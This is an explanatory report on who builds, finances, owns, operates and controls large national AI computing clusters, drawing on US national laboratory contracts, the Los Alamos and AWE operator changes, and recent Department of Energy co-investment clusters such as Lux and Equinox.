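# Who builds and controls national AI computing clusters: governments, private companies and the contracts between them

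## Large AI clusters, their owners and what control means

An AI computing cluster is a large group of specialised chips, networked within one facility or across closely linked sites to work together on one task. Developers use such clusters to train the leading AI models, and similar ones to run the finished models for customers. The largest clusters cost billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a city, and companies own most of them. Governments also want clusters, for research, for defence, or to avoid depending on someone else's. Each must settle who will build, pay for, own and run its cluster, and who will decide what it does. The term "national AI cluster" covers any large cluster meant to serve a country's public purposes, whoever owns it.

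### Why training takes a cluster

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output fits the training data. In each round, every chip handles its share of the data or the model, and the chips must exchange results before the next round can start.

Training a large AI model can take far more arithmetic than a single chip could do in a practical time. Nvidia's H100, which many AI companies use, performs just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that is enough for AI work. That figure comes from the specification used in counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) assumes that a training run gets about 40% of a chip's advertised speed. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations (a round number, for illustration) would take one H100 about 4,000 years. A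 hundred thousand H100s would take about fifteen days, provided that the network connecting them was fast enough.

Computing capacity is usually called "compute" and measured in chips, operations per second or total operations. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Much of this growth came from larger machines. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in the leading clusters and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. The longest training runs also became longer.

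Over the same years, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. This suggests that a government could train a leading model on a machine well below the record size, although the comparison leaves out the experiments that come before a final run. Those experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

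### What a cluster consists of, and how large the largest are

The chips are the costly part of an AI cluster. They have units for multiplying matrices, very fast memory and support for low-precision numbers, which ordinary processors lack or have much less of. The network connecting the chips matters nearly as much. Epoch AI points out that some owners install many of these chips without links fast enough for the most demanding AI work. A chip count alone therefore does not show whether a site could train a large model. A cluster also needs a building, a cooling plant and a power supply. The power that the computing hardware needs is called IT power, and the whole facility needs 20% to 50% more than that, according to Epoch AI.

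A cluster's parts last for very different lengths of time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its quarterly investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the statement in its tally of company spending. If a government buys a cluster outright and its costs split in the same way, about two-thirds of the money goes on equipment that lasts about six years.

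American companies own the five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI lists. The table gives Epoch AI's late November 2026 estimates and the users it names for each site. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
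| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX acquired. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Cursor makes coding software. Abilene's chips do more computing per watt than New Carlisle's, so Abilene has more computing capacity with less power.

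Growth has been very fast. In March 2025 the leading machine was the first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 MW of power and used hardware costing an estimated $7 billion, according to Pilz and colleagues. Colossus 2 has about seven times its computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. That trend rests on ten record-holders, and Epoch AI's simulations give a range of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI expects no site to get meaningfully beyond Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus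 2.

Outside analysts estimate all these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. On 6 November it still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, second behind New Carlisle.

"Data centre" is also a broader term than "cluster". Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator, even if no network connects them. The owner may also divide the site among many customers and jobs. The table therefore shows roughly how large a cluster each site could hold, not whether anyone uses all its chips for one task.

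Most of the money comes from company budgets. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, according to Fitzgerald. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. The four companies spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). SpaceX reportedly plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

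Capital investment covers more than AI clusters. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital investment in the third quarter. Still, Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking equalled 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier share.

### Who owns the capacity

In 2019 governments owned the leading machines, with the US Department of Energy's Summit and Sierra at the top. Summit had cost about $200 million in today's money. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of the first Colossus. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore, one of the US national laboratories that contractors run for the government.

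The fullest attempt to measure the change across all clusters is the dataset that Pilz and colleagues built and Epoch AI maintained. They searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists of supercomputers for machines with AI chips, and recorded each machine's owner, starting date and advertised speed. They then sorted the machines by owner:

- A cluster is private if its owner is a company.
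- It is public if its owner is a government body or a university.
- It is mixed if it has owners from both sectors, or if a government supplied more than 25% of the funding for a private project.

Epoch AI calculates each sector's share of computing capacity on a given day from the combined speed of all the clusters that had started operating by then. Companies held about 40% of the capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, according to Pilz and colleagues.

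Public capacity did not shrink during those years. It grew 1.8 times a year, which makes a 34-fold increase over six years. Private capacity grew 2.7 times a year, or nearly 390-fold. (The paper also gives a pair of rates, 2.7 and 1.9, for the largest machines in each sector. The rates here are for total capacity.) A modest-looking difference in yearly growth is enough to turn the shares upside down:

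- The ratio of private to public capacity grew by 2.7 ÷ 1.8 = 1.5 times a year.
- It began at 40:60, or about 0.67, and 80:15 is about 5.3, so it had to grow eightfold.
- At 1.5 times a year, growing eightfold takes ln 8 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 5.1 years.

That is a little quicker than the six years that passed. Epoch AI's later count, for May 2025, fits better. It also puts the private share at 80%, but splits the rest into 9% public and 11% mixed. At the same growth rates, the private-to-public ratio would take 6.4 years to go from 40:60 to 80:9, which is almost exactly the time from January 2019 to May 2025. Since the private share is the same in both counts, the public share may differ, at 15% and 9%, simply because the counts classified mixed projects differently. Either way, to hold its share, the government sector would have had to grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, like everyone else.

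The private and public shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its gaps are uneven. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's, whereas governments tend to announce theirs. Epoch AI estimates the private share at 69% to 87% and the public share at 5% to 16%, but it calculates these ranges by resampling the clusters it knows about, so they don't account for clusters that companies never disclosed.

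If the dataset included every public machine and all the missing chips belonged to companies, the public share of world capacity would be 15% of the 10% to 20% that the dataset covers, or 1.5% to 3%. That assumption is extreme, because governments surely have undisclosed machines, some of them secret. But the dataset's omissions probably lead it to overstate the public share, so the true figure for 2025 was more likely below 15% than above it.

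Epoch AI has since retired this dataset. It now estimates ownership from chip sales, so its figures do not depend on owners announcing their machines. The new figures group capacity by company and have no category for governments. By this estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. SpaceX, smaller cloud companies and Chinese technology firms hold additional compute, so the private share is at least 71%. The finding that companies own the great majority of AI compute looks reliable, but the exact public share remains uncertain.

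### Five roles and six decisions

In all of these counts, the word "owner" covers several different arrangements. Epoch AI says it assigns ownership informally. Some of the compute it credits to a technology company belongs partly to a property developer or outside investors, and some serves as security for loans. If an AI developer rents a machine from a cloud company, the machine counts as the cloud company's. For a government planning a cluster, separating five roles is more useful than naming a single owner.

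Builders design and construct the site and install the hardware. Financiers provide the money and bear the loss if the venture fails. Owners hold legal title to the chips, the building or both. Operators run the cluster day to day, which includes scheduling jobs, replacing failed parts and holding the administrator passwords. Users run their work on the chips.

Companies already split these roles among themselves. Meta is the main user but a minority owner of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. It has agreed to put up 20% of their expected $41 billion cost and will then pay rent to use them, according to Fitzgerald. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million.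 Rivals also rent to each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the first Colossus, which SpaceXAI owns.

None of the five roles amounts to control. Control is the power to make certain decisions about the cluster, and there are six that matter most:

- what kinds of work may run on it
- who gets time on it
- what security applies
- who may inspect it
- who may stop a run
- who keeps the trained model

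Contracts and laws can hand each of these to a different party. An invented case makes this easier to see. Say that a medium-sized country has a cluster of 50,000 chips called Fernhill. An engineering firm built it, a pension fund lent most of the money, and a property company owns both the building and the chips. A cloud company operates it. The science ministry has bought all the computing time for ten years, and the users are university researchers and one AI developer. The six decisions might then fall out like this:

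| Decision | Who makes it | Why that party can |
|---|---|---|
| What may run | The science ministry | Its contract lists permitted kinds of work |
| Who gets time | A panel of university scientists | The ministry has delegated the choice to it |
| What security applies | The foreign government that licensed the chips for export | The licence sets conditions |
| Who may inspect | The national audit office | A statute lets it follow public money |
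| Who may stop a run | The cloud company | Its engineers have administrator access |
| Who keeps a trained model | The AI developer | The terms of use leave results with the user |

Six parties make the six decisions. The property company owns every chip but makes none of these decisions while the contracts are in force. The pension fund makes none either, although it could take over the hardware if the property company stopped paying its debts.

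The ministry could write into its contract a legal right to stop any run, but somebody at the cloud company would still have to carry out the order, and the run would continue until they did. For decisions that cannot wait, the practical ability to act may matter more than the legal right to decide.

A trained model is a set of files, so once the developer has a copy, it can run the model on hardware anywhere. Cutting off the developer's access to Fernhill then gets the ministry nothing back. If the ministry cares what happens to models trained with public money, it has to settle that before training starts.

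### Four senses of "national"

Politicians and companies use "national" and "sovereign" loosely to describe clusters. The words can mean at least four things: that the cluster is in the country, that public money paid for it, that the state owns it, or that public bodies control it. One of these can be true of a cluster without the others.

Hosting a cluster is the weakest sense in which a country can control it. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the computing capacity in a dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, and China hosted about 15%, but they warn that a machine's location doesn't determine who owns it or who can use it. According to Epoch AI, the Emirati company G42 will own Stargate UAE, a planned cluster of up to two million H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI will use it.

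Public support for a project is weak evidence of who owns it. Nvidia uses the phrase "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but as far as Epoch AI can tell, companies own most of the resulting machines. The 25% threshold in the ownership data also means that a company cluster counts as simply private even if a government paid a fifth of the cost.

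Control is the hardest sense to judge from outside because it depends on the terms of contracts. Epoch AI's dataset includes a Microsoft system in Iowa that is cut off from the internet. US intelligence agencies have been able to analyse top-secret material on it since May 2024. The dataset correctly lists the system as privately owned, but the agencies probably did not leave the security rules and the choice of work to Microsoft.

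Fernhill is national in the first sense, and also in the second if the ministry's payments for computing time count as funding. It is not national in the third, because a property company owns it. Whether it is national in the fourth sense depends on the decision in question. Domestic public bodies decide what may run on the cluster and who may inspect it, a foreign government sets the security rules, and a private company can switch it off.

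## Publicly owned machines run by contractors

The US government funds and owns Frontier, the flagship supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, employs the people who run it. The University of Tennessee and Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation, set up UT-Battelle to manage the laboratory. This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO.

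### From the Manhattan Project to the national laboratories

The US Army already had contractors running government-owned ammunition plants when the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, applied the same arrangement to research. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), the federal government did not employ the physicists or manufacturing engineers needed to build the bomb. The Army Corps of Engineers therefore managed the project and hired universities and companies to do the work. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The University of Chicago ran the reactor research that grew into Argonne National Laboratory. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

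According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment at Los Alamos, and the university provided the employees and managers.

In *GOCO History in DOE*, Davis argues that hiring the staff directly into government would probably have failed even in wartime, because few suitable managers, scientists and engineers would have agreed to become government employees. He says it would also have slowed the work, and notes that Brookhaven National Laboratory was operating a year after a group of universities first met to discuss it. Davis knew the system well, having directed reactor development for the government in the 1950s and served as deputy energy secretary in the 1980s, but he was also defending it. He does not compare it with any large project that the government staffed itself.

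Congress kept the contractors after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and allowed it to hire companies to run government plants. The senators who drafted the act wanted a state monopoly on making bomb material but also the skill of American industry. The commission set the objectives and kept full access to information about the work, while the operators managed the work from day to day. The Department of Energy inherited the system in 1977, and today 16 of its 17 national laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO).

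GOCO is a broad label. The laboratories use one legal version of it, the management and operating contract, and the Department of Energy is the only US agency that does. Federal rules list the circumstances that suit such a contract:

- The work has to take place in facilities that the government owns or controls.
- The government needs an unusually close relationship with the contractor's staff, for instance over safety and security.
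- The work is largely separate from the contractor's other business.
- The work is long-term, and has to continue smoothly if the contractor changes.

### How the contract works

Oak Ridge publishes its contract, so it is possible to follow the terms one by one.

The government owns the laboratory's land, most of its buildings, and the equipment that the contractor buys with public money, including the supercomputers. The department's standard data clause also gives it ownership of technical data and software that the contractor first produces under the contract. That clause would probably cover an AI model that laboratory staff trained. But since 1980 universities and non-profit organisations have been able to take title to inventions they make with federal money, except that the department can keep title to inventions in its weapons and naval reactor programmes.

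UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, employs everyone who works under the contract. The laboratory's *Contract with the Department of Energy* (2022) requires UT-Battelle to be a separate company that exists only to run the laboratory. It can't take on other business or lend its staff to its parent organisations without permission, and the parents guarantee its performance. It therefore has no commercial data centres of its own to favour.

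The government reimburses the allowable costs of running the laboratory, including salaries, electricity and equipment. When the contractor writes a cheque, the US Treasury covers it overnight. The contractor can also earn a separate fee, which at Oak Ridge depends entirely on performance. UT-Battelle could earn at most $14.9 million a year between October 2020 and September 2024, about twice the roughly $7 million a year available in the contract's first years. The laboratory spends more than $2 billion a year, so the maximum fee is less than 1% of its spending. A contractor can accept so small a fee because it puts in almost no capital and bears almost none of the risk. If a supercomputer costs more than planned, the government normally pays the difference.

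The department grades each contractor every year. WTTW News' *Federal Report Card Scores Show Positive Trend for Argonne and Fermilab Contractors* (2025) explains the system for the ten laboratories under the department's Office of Science. Officials grade scientific, technical, managerial and operational work, and a B+ means the contractor met expectations. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, got a B on five of eight goals. The grades determine the contractor's fee, and under some contracts good grades also extend the contract.

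UChicago Argonne, the University of Chicago company that runs Argonne, won a competition in 2006 for a five-year contract with up to 15 one-year extensions. It earned all 15, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*. In July 2026 the department renewed the contract without a competition, and it now runs to September 2031, 25 years after the last competition.

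Competition is officially the norm, but federal rules favour the incumbent, since an agency should usually replace an operator only if it expects a meaningful improvement in performance or cost. About two years before a contract expires, department officials must send the energy secretary a package of options, and the secretary decides whether to extend the contract or open it to competition. The package covers the contractor's record, the disruption a change would cause and the likelihood that qualified rivals would bid.

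UT-Battelle's 2022 contract to run Oak Ridge National Laboratory capped the total duration at 302 months, a limit reached in March 2025. The Department of Energy then granted another five years. When the current term ends in March 2030, UT-Battelle will have run the laboratory for 30 years after a single competition, held in 1999.

Oak Ridge is an extreme case, but long gaps between competitions are common. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists 16 laboratory contracts. The department has put five of them out to competition since 2016, for Sandia, Los Alamos, Savannah River, Fermilab and Jefferson Lab. Stanford University has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962 without competition. Battelle, alone or with partners, runs seven of the 16 laboratories, which suggests that few organisations can make a credible bid. The Government Accountability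 Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, raised the same concern in *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016), which reported that about half of the department's spending on these contracts in 2015 went to contracts awarded without competition or after a single offer.

The government can also stop work before a contract ends. The contracting officer, the federal official with authority over the contract, can halt all or part of the work for up to 30 days by written order, for any reason. The officer must then cancel the order or terminate the work, unless the two sides agree on more time. The government may terminate for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong, but it must pay the reasonable costs of stopping. Any department employee can order a stop if there is imminent danger to people or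 the environment.

### Buying a supercomputer

UT-Battelle signs the purchase contract for a machine such as Frontier in its own name. Its subcontracts do not bind the government, although the Department of Energy oversees its purchasing and approves large projects in stages. UChicago Argonne buys in the same way. Argonne National Laboratory's *Request for Proposal* (2026) invited bids in May 2026 for a computing cluster called Artemis and gave vendors about a month to respond.

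A flagship machine takes much longer. The laboratory must first persuade the department that it needs one. Its staff then talk to vendors about the chips the vendors expect to have in several years, and write a request for proposals. The request sets targets, such as how fast the machine must run certain scientific programs, and leaves the design to the bidders. Laboratory specialists compare the bids, and the winner gets a contract with payments tied to milestones. While the vendor finishes its design, the laboratory prepares the building, cooling and power supply. After installation, the machine must pass acceptance tests of its functions, speed and stability.

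In 2018 the Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore laboratories jointly requested proposals for at least two machines, including Frontier for Oak Ridge, at $400 million to $600 million each. Cray, a supercomputer maker that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought soon afterwards, won the Frontier order with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. The contract was worth more than $600 million, including about $100 million for developing the technology. The same round of bidding produced El Capitan at Livermore.

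Frontier has nearly 38,000 AI-capable chips. In 2022 it became the first machine to perform 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard supercomputing test. The test uses high-precision numbers, which scientific simulations need, so the result isn't comparable with the low-precision speeds that AI companies advertise.

The next flagship, Discovery, is following much the same path. HPE will build it, again with AMD chips. The dates below are for the main steps of each purchase.

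| Step | Frontier | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | April 2018 | Mid-2024 |
| Announcement of the winner | May 2019 | October 2025 |
| Delivery | 2021 | 2028 |
| Full opening to users | April 2023 | 2029 |

Both take about five years from request to users. Discovery's price is less clear. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) gives a figure of more than $1 billion, but that combines public and private money and also covers Lux, a smaller co-financed machine that the department planned to have at Oak Ridge within months.

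Laboratories order machines years ahead so that they can get chips that do not exist yet and influence their design. Discovery's main AMD chip, for example, was still unreleased when the department announced the machine. This method has worked well for science. Oak Ridge National Laboratory counts seven flagship machines since 2004 in *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*, and each of the last four was at some point the fastest in the world.

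This record is less reassuring for a large AI cluster. The size of the largest single AI site has recently doubled every seven months, so a purchase that takes five years could fall far behind. The hardware in the first Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, more than ten times the value of the Frontier contract. The laboratories have shown that they can buy machines for hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody knows how well the same procedure would work for a purchase ten times larger.

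### A new operator at Los Alamos

Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangements are supposed to let the government change the operator while the facility keeps running. A change of operator at Los Alamos in 2006 tested this.

The University of California had run the laboratory since 1943 without having to compete for the contract. Around 2000 a series of scandals began over the handling of nuclear secrets, missing computer drives and misuse of laboratory purchasing cards. In April 2003 the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced that the department would open the contract to competition. He blamed systemic management failures by the university but praised the laboratory's science. Congress then required competitions for other laboratories that had gone more than 50 years without one.

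The university responded by forming Los Alamos National Security with Bechtel, an engineering company, and two nuclear contractors. The new company beat a rival bid from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas and took over in June 2006. It was meant to combine the university's science with industrial management, and the department raised the maximum annual fee from less than $10 million to more than $70 million. The company had to offer jobs to nearly all of the existing staff, so most of them kept doing the same work under a new employer.

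The new management also had serious failures. In 2013 the laboratory's director paused most work in its plutonium building over weaknesses in nuclear safety. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the contents. The repository closed for nearly three years. The department cut the operator's fee for that year by about 90%, to roughly $6 million, and later decided against extending the contract. After another competition in 2018, Triad National Security took over. Its members are Battelle, Texas A&M University and, again, the University of California.

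It is hard to say whether the 2006 change made the laboratory better or worse, since nobody can observe how the university would have done alone. A much larger fee and industrial partners did not prevent a very expensive mistake. The government was able to respond effectively by withholding most of a year's fee and replacing the company, and the laboratory stayed open throughout. But the competitions did little to change who runs the laboratories. The university has been part of every operator since 1943, and the incumbent universities also kept Lawrence Berkeley, Argonne, Ames and, with partners, Livermore when the department competed those contracts between 2005 and 2007.

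### Britain takes back its Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain went further and removed the private operator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, mainly at two sites in Berkshire that belong to the Ministry of Defence. Private companies had managed AWE since 1993. By 2020 the manager was a consortium of Lockheed Martin (51%), Serco (24.5%) and Jacobs (24.5%), whose contract was due to run until 2025.

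In November 2020 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced that the ministry would end the arrangement early. He said ownership would simplify and strengthen its relationship with AWE, make the ministry more agile in managing the nuclear deterrent and give taxpayers value for money. He did not publicly blame the consortium. Ten months earlier, the National Audit Office, which audits the British government, had reported on three nuclear construction projects, two of them at AWE. The projects were a combined £1.35 billion over their original budgets and between 1.7 and 6.3 years late. The auditors criticised the ministry for letting construction start before the designs were mature and for signing contracts that left it to bear the extra costs.

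The transfer took effect on 1 July 2021 and was legally simple. The ministry took over AWE plc, which employed the staff and had been managed by the consortium, so thousands of people kept the same employer.

Less is known about the result. AWE's work is largely secret, and its costs since 2021 also reflect a new warhead programme that would have been expensive under any owner. Public ownership removed the consortium's profit and one layer of negotiation. It did not undo the overruns, because the ministry inherited the unfinished buildings and had already been paying for them. It also did not end AWE's reliance on companies, since the plan from the start was to keep buying specialist help from them. The case is good evidence that a state can take back a GOCO facility without stopping its work, but weak evidence that public management is cheaper or better.

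### What the state controls

The six decisions that make up control of a cluster fall mostly to the government at Oak Ridge, at least on paper.

| Decision | Who makes it at Oak Ridge |
|---|---|
| What may run | The department, which assigns work to the laboratory and can change it |
| Who gets time | Shared: laboratory staff and outside reviewers run the largest programme, and the department runs another |
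| What security applies | The department sets the rules, and UT-Battelle carries them out |
| Who may inspect | The government, at all reasonable times |
| Who may stop a run | The contracting officer, through UT-Battelle's engineers |
| Who keeps a trained model | The government, if laboratory staff made it; for outside users it depends on their agreement |

The US government is in a stronger position than the owner of the invented Fernhill cluster, which made none of these decisions. But formal rights are less useful to an owner who can't judge what the operator is doing. The department has about 14,000 employees, while its operating contractors have about 100,000. GAO found that contractors often develop the vision and strategy for their own sites, and that the department uses the contractors' internal audits to oversee them. According to the Argonne Site Office's *Contract Management*,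 federal oversight of Argonne depends heavily on an assurance system that the contractor runs, although federal staff also make their own checks. If UT-Battelle's specialists recommend one vendor's supercomputer over another's, the department has few employees who could tell whether the recommendation is wrong.

The best reply to this worry is that the workforce stays at the site when the operator changes. The department's guide lists this as a normal feature of these contracts, and it happened at Los Alamos in 2006 and at AWE. The departing company takes its senior managers, but the engineers who know the machines remain. A contractor therefore can't threaten to leave with the expertise, which greatly weakens its bargaining position.

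I think that reply is largely right about the contractor, but it leaves two other kinds of dependence in place.

The government still needs the staff, who could leave for better-paid jobs, and the vendors. If it replaced UT-Battelle, Oak Ridge would still depend on HPE and AMD hardware and software until the next machine arrives.

The reply also holds only because the operator is a separate company whose staff work at one site. A cloud company hired to run a state-owned AI cluster might use the same engineers and management software as in its own data centres. If it lost the contract, both would leave with it, and the government would own a cluster that nobody there knew how to run. To get the protection that the national laboratories have, the government would need the first contract to require a dedicated company, staff who transfer to the next operator and a licence for that operator to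 use the software.

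## Privately financed clusters for public laboratories

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy began announcing AI clusters at its laboratories, with companies sharing the cost. A month later President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a department-led programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The department still buys some machines outright, including Discovery at Oak Ridge, but it now wants private money for much of the Genesis Mission's computing.

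The table shows who fills the main roles in each new arrangement. "Not stated" means the public announcements do not specify who fills that role.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the hardware | Who operates it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, at Oak Ridge | The department and companies, in undisclosed shares | Not stated | The laboratory | Genesis Mission projects and paying users, half each |
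| Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne | The department and companies, in undisclosed shares | Not stated | Not stated | Researchers and industry, in undisclosed shares |
| Proposed supercomputing centre at Argonne | Mainly private investors | Undecided | Undecided | Researchers, and organisations that reserve capacity |
| Data centre on leased land at Savannah River | A private developer | Probably the developer or its customers | Not stated | Not stated |
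| Pledges of AI tools and computing credits | The companies that pledged them | Probably the same companies | Probably the same companies | Genesis Mission researchers |

### Co-investment at Oak Ridge

Lux, the first of these clusters to open, is a co-investment, a deal in which a company and a public body both pay for a machine and share its computing time. AMD is the corporate investor and supplied the chips, and HPE built the servers. Lux opened to scientific users in mid-November 2026, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. That was nearly 13 months after the department announced it, and several months later than planned.

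Lux is small compared with the big commercial clusters. It has just over 4,000 chips in about 500 servers. At low precision, the chips together are about as fast as 10,000 H100s, which is less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2. In the first Genesis Mission projects on Lux, researchers will design fusion plants, build AI models of industrial materials and forecast river flows.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory operates Lux for the department under the same security controls as Frontier. Lux differs from Frontier mainly in who gets the time. It supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one node running for one hour). The laboratory dedicates half of them to the Genesis Mission and sells the other half for proprietary work, at the rate the department charges at its user facilities. The published total is about a fifth less than the 4.4 million node-hours that 500 nodes would supply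 if they ran all year. Some of the difference presumably goes to maintenance, and some to nodes that the laboratory keeps for permanent services.

Very few customers can share the paid half, because the minimum purchase is large:

- Half of 3.5 million is 1.75 million node-hours a year, or 875,000 every six months.
- A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six months, which is about 40 nodes running without a break.
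- So the paid half has room for at most 875,000 ÷ 175,000 = 5 customers at a time.

AMD will be one of them, since it plans to use Lux for development and testing. It will also offer some of the reserved time to new partners. In November, Arena Physica, which builds AI models of electromagnetic fields, announced that it would train its next model with AMD on Lux, as EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026) reported. Arena did not disclose how much time it would get.

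It isn't clear whether AMD or the laboratory controls the paid half. Oak Ridge describes it as time for public and private partners, and tells interested organisations to apply to the laboratory. But The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* cites the laboratory as saying that this half will be available to AMD. Both could be true if AMD has first claim on the time and lets others use what it doesn't need.

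The funding is even less clear. AMD, like the department, gives only a combined figure for Lux and Discovery. *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) reports that spokespeople for the laboratories gave no further details of who was paying how much. TechRadar, citing the trade publication StorageReview, reports that HPE contributed $37 million in kind.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes in his online notes that, as he understands it, AMD will buy time from the laboratory at a price that covers the laboratory's costs. If he is right, "co-investment" could mean either of two quite different deals.

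In one possible deal, AMD pays for its share of the time in advance through its investment, and loses money if nobody wants that time. In the other, AMD puts in some money or cheap chips at the start and pays for its time as it goes. That would make it more like an anchor customer, a buyer whose advance commitment to take capacity helps a facility raise financing. If AMD could later cut its purchases, the department might be left with unsold time on a machine it still had to run. The sale of time at a standard rate fits the second deal better, but the two sides could have agreed on a mixture.

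The list of partners has also changed. Lux was originally going to use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the government would share capacity with AMD, HPE and Oracle. Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. Outsiders never saw the original terms, so they can't tell whether this change affected who pays or who gets computing time.

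### Equinox, Solstice and the search for $6 billion

Argonne National Laboratory's partnership with Nvidia and Oracle is much more ambitious. *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced two machines that would use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Equinox would have 10,000 chips and arrive in 2026. Solstice would have 100,000, but the partners gave no date for it. A Blackwell chip is somewhat more than twice as fast as an H100 at low-precision work, so Solstice would have roughly a sixth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

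Oracle also agreed to give the department's researchers immediate access to AI chips in its cloud. The department could therefore start with rented computing and move to machines on the Argonne campus later.

The partners described the deal as one of "shared investments and shared computing power". They did not publish how either would be divided, or say who would own and operate the two machines. Argonne normally buys a supercomputer in its own name and runs it with its own staff. Oracle runs clusters and rents out time on them. The choice between these models would determine whether the laboratory's engineers or Oracle's hold the administrator passwords.

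Equinox had probably not opened by mid-November 2026, because Oak Ridge then described Lux as the first major addition to the department's computing for the Genesis Mission. An undated Argonne National Laboratory web page, *Next-Generation AI Systems*, describes both machines as "in the planning stages" and places Equinox in an existing building.

On 21 July 2026 Argonne published a request for information about a 100,000-chip centre on its campus, the National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation. A request for information is market research in which organisations describe what they could offer. It doesn't commit the laboratory or the respondents to anything.

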